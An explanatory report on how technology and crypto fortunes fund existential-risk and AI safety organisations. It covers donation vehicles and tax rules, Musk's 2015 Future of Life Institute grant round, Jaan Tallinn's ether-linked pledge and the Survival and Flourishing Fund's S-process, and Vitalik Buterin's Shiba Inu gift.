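# Private funding of existential-risk organisations by technology founders and crypto holders

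## How a large private gift reaches an existential-risk organisation

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Organisations that work on these risks focus mostly on advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Some do technical research, for instance on how to make an AI system behave as its designers intend. Others study policy, train newcomers to the field, hold conferences or lobby governments. Most are charities or university centres with little or nothing to sell.

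Existential-risk organisations have relied on private donors partly because their work did not suit the usual funders of research. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity that funds such work, told applicants in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) that a project suited to its grants would generally be too long-term, too speculative or too far from any product for the National Science Foundation, the US military's research agency DARPA or a company's research department. Another reason is that a lower risk of extinction benefits everyone, including people not yet born, so no single customer, company or country gains enough from it to pay for much of the work, whereas a rich person who finds the arguments convincing can choose to fund it anyway.

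A few such people have supplied much of the money, and most of them made their fortunes in technology companies or cryptocurrency:

- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, co-founded the internet-calling service Skype.
- Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.
- Sam Bankman-Fried founded the crypto exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022.
- Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures.
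- The founders and staff of the AI company Anthropic hold shares in it.
- Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.

### Who legally holds the money

The simplest route is a direct gift. The donor can set conditions beforehand on what the money is for or when the charity may spend it, but the charity's board controls the money afterwards. An ordinary public charity does not have to spend a minimum amount each year. It also does not have to tell the public who its donors are, according to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*.

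Many very rich donors set up a private foundation, a charity funded by one person or family. Its directors legally control the money, but the donor usually picks the directors and can be one of them. In return, the foundation faces stricter rules. Section 4942 of the U.S. Code requires it to pay out roughly 5% of the market value of its investments each year. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that falls short owes a 30% tax on the missing amount, and a further 100% if it has not made up the difference within 90 days of a notice. Payouts above the minimum count towards later years, for up to five years. The foundation must also publish its tax return, including the names of its contributors.

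A foundation that misses the 5% payout rule can add the shortfall to the next year's minimum. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk's foundation gave away $160 million in 2022, $193 million less than the rule required. In 2024 it fell short for the fourth year running, according to Newser's *Musk's $14B Charity Doesn't Have a Very Far Reach*, despite donating a record $474 million. Of that sum, $370 million went to a Texas charity run by Musk's top aide, so a foundation can meet much of its quota by giving to a charity run by someone close to the donor.

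Another $35 million from Musk's foundation went into a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that lets the donor take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. The IRS explains that the charity has legal control of the money once it arrives, and the donor keeps only the right to advise. Host charities nearly always follow the advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022).

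Donor-advised funds don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year. On average they pay out far more than foundations must, 23.8% of assets in the 2020 financial year, but many accounts are idle. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of 2,600 accounts at Michigan community foundations in which 35% paid out nothing in 2020. The Baker Institute's *Do Donor-Advised Funds Need More Regulation?* points out that the organisations hosting the funds need not publish payouts account by account, so outsiders can't see which accounts are idle. The charity receiving the money can't be certain whose it is either, according to Ohio State News' *US regulators scramble to catch up with boom in donor-advised funds*, so it could mistake one supporter for three.

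A donor who gives through a limited liability company owns it and makes all its decisions. The company is not a charity, has no minimum payout and publishes no list of grants. It can make grants, invest in start-ups or pay for political campaigning. However, the donor gets a tax deduction only when the company gives to a charity, not when the donor moves money into the company.

A new project often has no charitable status, so a registered charity, known as a fiscal sponsor, receives and administers its money. The sponsor legally owns the funds and is accountable for them to the tax authority, while the project's leaders run the work under an agreement with the sponsor. There is no minimum yearly payout, and the sponsor's public return covers the whole charity, often without a breakdown by project. The Future of Life Institute relied on a similar arrangement in 2015. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015)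 told researchers without an institution that many organisations would administer a grant for them.

### Giving shares and tokens instead of cash

Founders and early crypto holders mostly own assets that cost them very little and have since risen enormously in value. If they pay US tax, they do better to donate the asset than to sell it and donate the cash. The charity owes no tax when it sells the asset. The donor can generally deduct the full market value of an asset held for more than a year, including the untaxed gain, according to the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*.

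In this example, a founder owns shares worth $10 million that cost almost nothing. The example assumes a capital gains tax of 23.8% and a deduction worth 35 cents on the dollar, the most a top-bracket donor can get from 2026 according to Kiplinger's *3 Major Changes to the 2026 Charitable Deduction*.

| | Give the shares | Sell, then give the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains tax | $0 | $2.38 million |
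| Charity receives | $10 million | $7.62 million |
| Donor saves through the deduction | $3.5 million | $2.67 million |

The charity ends up $2.38 million better off and the donor about $830,000 better off. The Treasury makes up the difference.

A donor can deduct gifts of appreciated assets to a public charity only up to 30% of a year's income, compared with 60% for cash, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What value of property contributed to charity can be considered* (2024). The founder above would need an income of about $33 million to use the whole deduction in one year, and someone with billions in assets can have much less income than that. Unused deductions carry over to later years. From 2026, donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of income, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025).

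Avoiding capital gains tax may matter more to very rich donors than the deduction, at least if they would otherwise have sold the assets. Wikipedia's *Musk Foundation* gives an estimate of up to $2 billion in avoided tax for the Tesla shares that Musk donated in 2021. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) traced that gift to Musk's own foundation. At 23.8%, the tax on $5.7 billion would be less than $1.4 billion, so the estimate must include something besides federal capital gains tax.

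The deduction also depends on the vehicle. A gift to most private foundations earns a deduction only for what the asset originally cost, unless the asset is stock with a quoted price on an exchange. Tokens and shares in a private start-up don't qualify for that exception, so the founder's $10 million deduction would shrink to almost nothing. Giving the same tokens to a donor-advised fund would earn the full deduction, which gives crypto holders a strong reason to use one. The IRS treats crypto as property, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Qualified appraisal required for charitable contributions of cryptoassets* (2023) reported that IRS lawyers advised staff that year to refuse deductions above $5,000 without a qualified appraisal. RSM's *Crypto donations must adhere non cash substantiation rules* says this applies even though exchanges publish a price every second.

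An appraisal can be useful for a very large gift even when the asset has a quoted price. The IRS tells donors who give a large number of identical items to value them at the price that comparable quantities sell for. In its example, a donor who bought 500 religious books for $1,000 can normally deduct no more than $1,000, even though their supposed retail value is $3,000. A large block of a thinly traded token raises the same problem, since selling it all will push the price down. The charity can spend only the realised value, meaning what the asset sells for, and this can be far below the quoted price on the day of the gift.

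### Four ways of choosing grants

Elsewhere in philanthropy, donors most often choose recipients with the help of staff, who investigate and debate possible grants, then make recommendations to the donor. Good Ventures has mostly given this way, on the advice of Open Philanthropy, which now operates as Coefficient Giving. Staff can ask applicants follow-up questions and rework budgets with them. The process can also be very informal. According to Fortune, several recipients of Musk Foundation money told reporters that their main contact there was Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player turned philanthropist.

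In an open call, anyone can apply by a deadline, and the funder judges applications against published criteria. This reaches people the funder has never met, but it also requires a lot of unpaid work, most of it by applicants who will get no funding.

In regranting, a donor or fund gives budgets to regrantors, usually people outside its staff, who choose which grants to make. The FTX Future Fund used regrantors on a large scale, and the online platform Manifund has its regrantors explain their choices in public. A regrantor who knows a small field can fund someone within days. But regrantors often know the applicants personally, which creates conflicts of interest.

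Finally, a funder can have a panel of evaluators judge the same applications and combine their views by a rule. The S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to distribute money from Tallinn and others, turns evaluators' numerical estimates of the value of extra money into grant amounts. Funders mix these methods, since an open call only determines how applications are collected and someone still has to judge them.

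### Musk's $10 million and the 2015 grant round

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Tallinn alone paid for it. Leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI safe, and Musk, an adviser to the institute, responded with $10 million. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced the gift on 15 January (CSER, 2015). A week later the institute opened a competition for about $6 million of the money and kept the remaining $4 million for later rounds.

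The call offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and larger grants for a policy research centre. Work that merely made AI more capable did not qualify. Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words and a rough budget. A panel screened these and invited the stronger applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by mid-May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists then ranked them mainly by expected good per dollar.

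Musk's money went into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The institute collected the applications, had experts review them and advised the fund, which then paid the researchers' universities. Legally, the grants came from the community foundation rather than from Musk or the institute.

About 300 researchers asked the Future of Life Institute for a total of $105 million, and 16 reviewers assessed their proposals, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). On 1 July the institute named 37 winners. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) put the total awarded at about $7 million. The awards listed in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million, and the institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

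Thirty-two of the awards went to research projects. The smallest was $20,000, to Kaj Sotala at Theiss Research, and the largest was $342,727, to Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Half were below about $130,000, and ten were below $100,000, the bottom of the advertised range. Nick Bostrom at Oxford received a separate award of $1.5 million for a centre on AI strategy, more than a fifth of the round's total. Four smaller awards paid for conferences and training.

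Musk's money could not have covered all of this. Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start, and it added $1,186,000 after its staff concluded in spring that a number of promising proposals would go unfunded under the $6 million cap. The decision is a good example of the staff method. Howie Lempel, a program officer, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and staff talked to applicants and academics. They also considered whether Musk would raise the cap if the proposals were good enough, and decided that this was unlikely.

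Besides the cap, Musk's donation came with a condition that the institute spend it evenly, $2 million a year for three years. If one-year projects took $500,000 of the first year's $2 million, that amount would go unspent in each of the next two years because no new projects would start, and the round could spend only $5 million of its $6 million. Open Philanthropy's money came without that restriction. Lempel also reworked the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year pattern.

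When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei's seat on the first-round panel may have mattered as much as the money. Amodei argued for 11 proposals, of which ten advanced and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff thought those ten would probably have been eliminated without Amodei's support.

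The round as a whole is harder to judge. By early 2017 the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, but those figures only measure activity. Open Philanthropy rated 13 projects as especially promising for the field or good enough that it might have funded them itself, with low confidence in both cases. It thought eight other grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It considered these people fairly likely to have done similar work anyway. Its staff had also grown more worried about academics relabelling their existing research as safety work, which the institute had warned applicants against.

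Some of the problems came from the design of the grant programme. Reviewers wanted small budgets, and finalists heard that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants considered withdrawing because so little money hardly justified writing a 15-page proposal. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason why deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress in AI since, was under-represented. The winning projects averaged around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. Winners of three-year grants received three consecutive one-year grants, each subject to renewal, which made hiring harder.

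Open Philanthropy also complained that its partner, the institute, was asking it for money while helping it judge the proposals. The first round had far fewer strong proposals than the institute's figures had implied. Any intermediary between a donor and the final recipients has an incentive to overstate how many proposals deserve funding.

### Volatility and concentration

Musk pledged a sum in dollars, so a fall in Tesla's share price would not have shrunk the pledge. Many later gifts in this field came as shares or tokens, or depended on their price, which exposed them to volatility, the size of the swings in that price. Funding concentration, the degree to which a field or organisation depends on one or a few donors, was high in the 2015 grant round. Musk supplied about five-sixths of the round's budget, and one condition on that money nearly decided which projects could win.

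A hypothetical charity spends $2 million a year, has $2 million in reserve, and gets all its income from one person, who gives it 1,000 tokens every January. At $2,000 a token, the gift covers the budget. If the price then falls by 70%, the next gift brings in $600,000, and the charity takes $1.4 million from its reserve to keep its staff. If the price stays down, the charity receives another $600,000 the following January and runs out of money that August.

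If the price stays the same but the donor loses interest, dies or goes bankrupt, the charity's income drops to zero, and it has twelve months to find another donor who will give $2 million a year.

Ten donors giving $200,000 each would protect the charity well against one person's change of heart. If each donor has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year, the average annual loss is $200,000 whether the charity has one donor giving $2 million or ten giving $200,000 each. But with one donor it has a 10% chance of losing everything, while with ten who decide independently it has roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of losing more than half its income. The donors are not independent if they all hold the same token, because a crash cuts every gift at once.

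A rise in the token's price can also harm a charity. If the price triples, the January gift is worth $6 million. A charity that hires enough people to spend it still has a $6 million budget when the price falls back, and its old reserve covers only four months of that budget.

Actual reserves can cover much less than a year of spending. The Future of Life Institute took in $45.2 million in 2025, spent $44.3 million on its programmes, and ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements*. Those assets would cover about five weeks of programme spending, though related organisations may hold more. Unlike the invented charity, the institute could cut its grants to other charities, which made up $26.7 million of the programme spending, before cutting its own staff. The charities that depend on those grants would then lose funding.

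## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn, who paid for the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, helped to set up and finance the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). Skype made him rich, but by late 2020 he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency and donated it directly to avoid capital gains tax, Fortune (2020) reported. He gave the London AI company Faculty 350 ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, then worth about $316,000. These gifts paid for work on everyday problems with AI, such as biased algorithms. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic.

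The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, used to make grants with Tallinn's money. It decided to hand that work over, and Andrew Critch, who had been central to it, oversaw the change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 and gave out $2.01 million in its first round.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a virtual fund. It collects applications, runs the evaluation and announces recommendations, and then Tallinn pays the charities. For many projects, the money goes to a fiscal sponsor. One sponsor, Ashgro, is listed as a recipient for eight grants announced in 2025.

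Other donors have joined some of the rounds, including Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the crypto networks Ripple and Stellar. Tallinn was the largest funder in 2021 and the only one in 2025. The co-funders' share is hard to work out from the published totals, but it was probably at least a fifth in 2020, when the fund's two rounds totalled $5.4 million and Tallinn's own grants from all sources totalled $4.3 million. Some of the payments may have been made in 2021, which would make the co-funders' share look bigger than it was.

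### A pledge tied to the price of ether

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn publicly committed to fund grants every year from 2020 to 2024. Each year's total would be at least 20,000 times the lowest price of one ether in that year. Only "endpoint grants" counted, meaning grants to organisations that do the work themselves instead of passing the money on.

| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum he owed | What he gave |
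|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not stated | about $2 million | $4.3 million |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million |

The figures come from the overviews Tallinn published every spring, beginning with *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021). Over the five years, he gave about $144 million, compared with a minimum of about $102 million.

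Using the year's lowest price made the pledge safe for Tallinn, since 20,000 ether would have covered it on any day of the year. It also made the pledge much steadier than ether itself. Ether rose above $4,800 in November 2021, making 20,000 ether worth about $96 million. Tallinn owed only $14.4 million because the year's lowest price came in early January. Ether lost about two-thirds of its value in 2022, but the minimum pledge still rose because that year's lowest price was higher than 2021's. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (2023) reported $23 million of grants, slightly more than the year before.

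The drawback for charities is that nobody knows the year's lowest price until 31 December. A charity could use the March price to work out the most the pledge would require Tallinn to give that year, but not the least. The pledge also covered his total giving and promised nothing to any particular organisation.

It is unclear whether the pledge made Tallinn give more. He exceeded the minimum every year, by 16% in 2022 and by 85% in 2023, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024), so the minimum never visibly constrained him. His ability to find enough good grants sometimes limited his giving. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022), he mentioned a large charitable project outside that year's figures and said that the S-process alone could not handle that much money. He also noted that $1.9 million of the 2021 total had gone to grantmaking organisations,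 so part of it might not count. He later said that the fund's rounds were also limited by crypto prices and by how much of his wealth he could readily turn into cash.

The pledge ended with 2024, and the last report, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), did not include a new formula. Tallinn said only that he had already made over $4 million of grants in the first quarter of 2025 and had promised at least $10 million to that year's round. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for spending the money before advanced AI arrived, he said he did not. He was very uncertain about the timing, and even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious to him what to spend it on.

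### How the S-process works

The "S" stands for simulation. The software shows the funder and the recommenders, as the fund calls its evaluators, how the grants would change if the funder trusted different people with different amounts of money. How this works in practice is clearest from the second round of 2021, which distributed $9.6 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of its six recommenders, later wrote about it at length.

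Tallinn first asked a number of people whether they would like to take part. He chose the final group partly at random and partly by rules of thumb, such as seeking a range of views and a mix of new and returning members.

The recommenders then read the list of applicants and declared their conflicts of interest. At the first meeting the group voted on each declared conflict. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but had to stay out of the discussion and could not fund it. Mowshowitz had to stand aside on Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, because he wrote there often and was close to its staff. He agreed with the decision but thought it had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

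Next, each recommender estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation. There were three settings:

- the value of the first dollar
- the last useful dollar, meaning the amount beyond which more money would do no good
- the curvature of the line between those two points, which determines whether the value drops quickly at first or holds up and drops later.

The list also included an imaginary organisation called "hold". Money given to it went back to the funders for future rounds.

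The recommenders spent several weeks revising these numbers. They read applications, interviewed some of the applicants and met to argue about the cases where the software showed they disagreed most. They could change their numbers until the end of the last meeting.

The funders decided how much money each recommender would direct by using software to draw a curve for each one, showing the value of letting that person direct another dollar. In 2021 the most trusted recommender directed about twice as much as the least trusted, not counting money that went back to the funders.

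Finally, the software gave out the money in turns until it ran out. On each turn, a simulated version of one recommender gave $1,000 to the organisation where that recommender's curves showed the most value. If two recommenders liked the same organisation, a grant from one reduced the value to the other of giving it more, so the other could fund something else.

Tallinn is not bound by the result. In recent rounds the funder has been able to make final adjustments to the amounts, and he can also fund organisations that the process did not endorse. The Survival and Flourishing Fund included one such grant, from Tallinn to MIT, in its total for the second round of 2023.

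### Two recommenders and three projects

Suppose recommenders A and B have $100,000 each to give to projects P, Q and R, and the value each assigns to a project's next dollar falls in a straight line as the project receives more money. If the first dollar is worth *v* and the value reaches zero at *L* dollars, then after a project has received *x* dollars, the next dollar is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*L*).

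| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A's first dollar | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Value of B's first dollar | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Last useful dollar | $100,000 | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| Grant if A and B act separately | $54,000 | $46,000 | $100,000 |
| Grant from averaged curves | $65,000 | $59,000 | $76,000 |

Acting separately, A funds P first. Once P has $40,000, its next dollar is worth 6, the same as Q's first, so A divides the remaining $60,000 so that the two values stay equal. The value of another dollar falls more than three times as fast for P as for Q, so Q gets most of the $60,000. A's money runs out when another dollar to either project would be worth about 4.6.

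B gives all $100,000 to R, because even the last dollar is worth 3 to B there, while a dollar to P is never worth more than 2.

If the software averaged the curves instead, it would put the $200,000 in one pot and use the mean of the two opinions. The first dollar would then be worth 6 at P, 3 at Q and 4 at R. The money would run out when another dollar to any of them was worth about 2.1. R would get $24,000 less than before, because A's zero would lower its average. When A and B allocated their money separately, A's opinion of R had no effect because B had enough to fund R alone.

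The difference between averaging scores and giving each recommender a separate budget grows with the number of recommenders. If one of six recommenders rates a project at 9 and the other five rate it at zero, the average is 1.5, no better than a project that all six consider barely worth funding. With separate budgets, the first project has a good chance of a grant from the recommender who rated it 9, while the second may get nothing because every recommender has something better to fund. The fund says it designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them are excited about.

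Another advantage of separate budgets is that nobody gains by using bigger numbers. If B doubles both ratings, to 4 for P and 16 for R, B's $100,000 still goes to R. With averaged curves, R's grant would rise from $76,000 to about $108,000, mostly at the expense of Q. This matters because the ratings have no common unit. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates of impact should differ between organisations by factors of ten or more, but nobody in his round entered numbers that far apart, and in practice the recommenders were mostly ranking the applicants.

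### Speculation grants

A full round takes six to eight months, which is a long wait for a small organisation, so the fund introduced speculation grants to distribute some money sooner. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses trusted people, called speculators, and gives each a budget. A speculator can approve a request alone, and most organisations then receive the money within a month.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was among the first speculators. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), he wrote that Tallinn was providing $200,000 for him to give to charities of his choice, ideally ones with some bearing on the survival and flourishing of civilisation.

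A speculation grant is an advance on the amount the recommenders later decide. The fund subtracts the advance if they recommend more, and the organisation keeps the excess if they recommend less. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, had already received $433,911 when the recommenders decided on $289,000. Seven organisations received more than the recommenders decided on, by a total of $590,000.

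The speculators' budgets are topped up in the next round for the grants they have made, so they have a reason to back projects they expect the recommenders to like. They don't know in advance who the recommenders will be.

A speculation grant provides early money and also secures a place in the round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, only applications with such a grant are guaranteed consideration, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. A recommender can let in an application without one, but rarely does. An unknown applicant therefore usually needs to convince a speculator first, and some speculators are anonymous. But the applicant needs to convince only one, and the recommenders no longer have to study every application.

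### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $34.33 million in recommendations, well above the estimate of $10 million to $20 million. All five rounds from the second half of 2022 to the end of 2024 also exceeded their estimates, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page. One of them gave out $21 million after an estimate of $10 million.

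Of the twelve recommenders in 2025, six were on the Main Track. Three were on a Freedom Track, for projects meant to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three were on a Fairness Track, for projects that use AI to help people with little power. All twelve could fund any application.

| Who recommended the money | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
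| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none given | $3.58 million |

The three Freedom Track recommenders directed almost as much money as the six on the Main Track. Very little of that money can have gone to projects concerned only with freedom, because applications flagged for that track alone received $1.11 million from all the recommenders. Applications flagged for neither special track received $18.91 million. The fund acknowledged that so many recommenders had directed money outside their own tracks that the tracks meant less than it had intended.

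Funding for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, shows how much can depend on a few people. The Main Track recommended $46,000 for the institute and the Freedom Track $1,561,000. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the institute, and conflict-of-interest rules presumably kept them from funding it, so the gap was not purely a difference of opinion. But if the three Freedom Track recommenders had shared the view of the other four Main Track recommenders, the institute would have received a small fraction of its $1.6 million.

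The Synthetic Mean Recommender is an extra, simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence even if some use bigger numbers. It directed about a tenth of the money, and some of its choices were organisations that many recommenders liked but few strongly favoured. FAR AI, a safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nothing from it, though by then the Freedom Track may already have given the institute as much as the average recommender thought useful.

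The published grants ranged from $15,950 for the Millennium Project, a network of futurists, to $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 recommended organisations by the work described on their websites, and estimated that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund started making some of its recommendations as matching pledges, which are promises to add money in a fixed ratio to what other donors give, up to a limit. The applicant chooses the deadline and the ratio, from 0.25 to 4 dollars for each outside dollar. Tallinn called this an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely, because the fund's money was becoming "ridiculously contested".

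Applicants did not have to accept a match, but doing so raised their rating because the software counted the good that the outside money would do as part of the grant's value. This probably helped most at low ratios, where the organisation had to raise the most. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, chose a ratio of 0.25, so it had to raise $2.78 million elsewhere to collect its full $696,000.

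The matching pledges cover 29 organisations and total $8.83 million. To collect the full amount, the organisations would have to raise about $15.4 million from other donors. For some, the match was most of the grant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had $215,000 from speculation grants, and the remaining $1,392,000 was a one-to-one match that expired at the end of 2025.

The pledges give charities a reason to look for more donors, which is useful in a field that relies on a few large funders. However, the other donors may not be giving more than they would have anyway. A charity that already expects a large grant from elsewhere can use it to claim the match, so the pledge works much like an ordinary grant. A charity with no other supporters depends most on Tallinn, but it may lose the money altogether.

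The fund has also tried a simpler way of bringing in other donors. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), it published what the recommenders would have funded next if Tallinn had provided more money. Other donors could fund these opportunities without repeating the evaluation.

### The 2026 rounds

The fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. It kept the three tracks, with $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million for each of the others. It also added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million each. Human self-enhancement includes research on raising human intelligence, which the fund hopes would let people keep pace with AI.

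Each of the new rounds has its own recommenders, chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The fund wanted to reach work that earlier rounds had tended to leave out. Although the range of causes has grown, Tallinn is still the only funder.

Tallinn also tells applicants his funding priorities. These include ways of restricting AI, such as data-centre certification, speed limits on development, liability laws and off-switches, and constructive uses of AI, such as assisting human intelligence.

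The fund requires individual researchers to find a fiscal sponsor before applying. Companies can also apply, and may receive either a grant or an investment. By default, recipients must release any intellectual property that results from a grant under open licences, with exceptions for work such as tamper-proof hardware that publication would make less secure.

Applications closed between April and July. The fund planned to announce the main recommendations in September and those for the three theme rounds by the end of November. Payments for the theme rounds could take until March 2027. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed all the recommendations as pending.

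### What Mowshowitz objected to

Mowshowitz had a high opinion of the other recommenders in 2021, who he thought worked hard and did not try to game the software despite having plenty of chances. For instance, if two recommenders wanted to fund the same organisation, each had an incentive to wait for the other to pay. Most of his complaints were about what the process rewarded in applicants.

Mowshowitz thought that applicants did better by asking for more money. In the example above, suppose P persuades A that it could use $200,000 instead of $100,000, and nothing else changes. P's curve now falls half as fast, so its grant rises from $54,000 to $87,500 and Q's drops from $46,000 to $12,500, even though P's first dollar does no more good than before. A recommender could correct for this by bending the curve, but Mowshowitz felt that choosing a curve to get a particular grant was a somewhat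 dishonest way to use the system. The developers were planning to let recommenders enter any curve that never rises, instead of using the three settings. This would make it easier to show a sudden drop in value after, say, the first $100,000, but a large request could still influence the recommender who draws the curve.

Mowshowitz also thought the process favoured insiders. The recommenders had full-time jobs and many applications to read, so they relied on what they or their friends already knew. Some organisations received hundreds of thousands of dollars, or more, after one person had investigated them for a few hours. Unknown applicants had a harder time, and many potential applicants had never heard of the fund. More than half of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism. Mowshowitz is not an effective altruist and has deep disagreements with the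 movement, so this probably troubled him more than it did most of his colleagues.

The tracks and theme rounds are the most direct response, since they bring in recommenders with other backgrounds. In 2025 the Fairness Track funded a laboratory at Cornell University and the AI & Democracy Foundation, neither of which received anything from the other tracks, but it directed only 5% of that round's money. Speculation grants give newcomers a quick route to funding, but the people who make them have that role because Tallinn or one of his advisers trusts them. Mowshowitz wanted the fund to pay researchers to look into every applicant before the recommenders started, which would have dealt with the shortage of time more directly.

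He also worried that one enthusiast could fund something that everyone else considered harmful. The software treated projects that the others found dull the same as projects they found dangerous. In his round the fund supported a project at the Foresight Institute that he believed would do active harm. The original rules would have let him keep that grant off the public list but not stop it. The recommenders had unanimously given up this power because not objecting would have looked like approval. He suggested letting people enter negative values, and paying first for the organisations that most recommenders would fund on their own.

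The fund has since partly addressed this. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, and in 2025 at least two disowned a $667,000 grant to a company called Ovelle Bio. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gives some weight to broad support, but it allocates only a tenth of the money. Neither measure stops a grant that has one determined backer.

Finally, Mowshowitz thought there was too much money. None of the six recommenders would have spent the whole $9.6 million alone, and together they came close only by funding everything that any of them liked. He blamed this partly on crypto, which had made many people in and around the field rich faster than anyone could start good organisations. An applicant only had to look better than nothing. Organisations that received large grants then felt pressure to spend them, since money in the bank makes it harder to ask for more. The recommenders told some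 recipients not to hurry, but he had no idea whether this would help.

None of the later changes to the S-process deals with this directly. But by 2025 Tallinn was saying that the fund had far more applicants than it could pay for, even though that year's round was more than three times as large as the one Mowshowitz had worked on. The new difficulty is adding donors without having them all wait for each other to pay. After working with Critch and the S-process developers, Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightcone Commons in 2026, a grant platform that tries to solve this by dividing a project's cost among the funders who want it. Funders don't have to commit money in advance, and the platform has completed its first round.

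## Vitalik Buterin's Shiba Inu gift to the Future of Life Institute

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, became the Future of Life Institute's largest donor with one gift of Shiba Inu tokens in 2021. He has had no say in how the institute spends the money, whereas Jaan Tallinn funds grants in yearly rounds and can change his priorities before each one.

The tokens were Shiba Inu (SHIB), a meme coin, a type of cryptocurrency that trades mostly on jokes and online enthusiasm, with no business behind it. Its anonymous creator, who goes by Ryoshi, launched it in August 2020 and sent half of all the tokens to Buterin, who hadn't asked for them. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reports that Ryoshi argued the coin would grow as long as Buterin didn't sell. Promoters could also tell buyers that Buterin owned half the supply.

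By May 2021 the quoted value of Buterin's tokens had passed $1 billion. In a March 2026 post on X, retold in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026), Buterin wrote that he had expected the bubble to burst and had hurried to dispose of the tokens. He phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to go to his closet and read out a 78-digit number, which he added to another 78-digit number from a paper in his backpack.

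Buterin sold what tokens he could for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities. By his account, he then gave half of the remaining tokens to CryptoRelief, a grassroots fund for Covid-19 relief in India, and half to the Future of Life Institute. The institute had shown him a plan that covered all the major existential risks, including biotechnology, nuclear weapons and AI, as well as promoting peace and helping people find out what is true.

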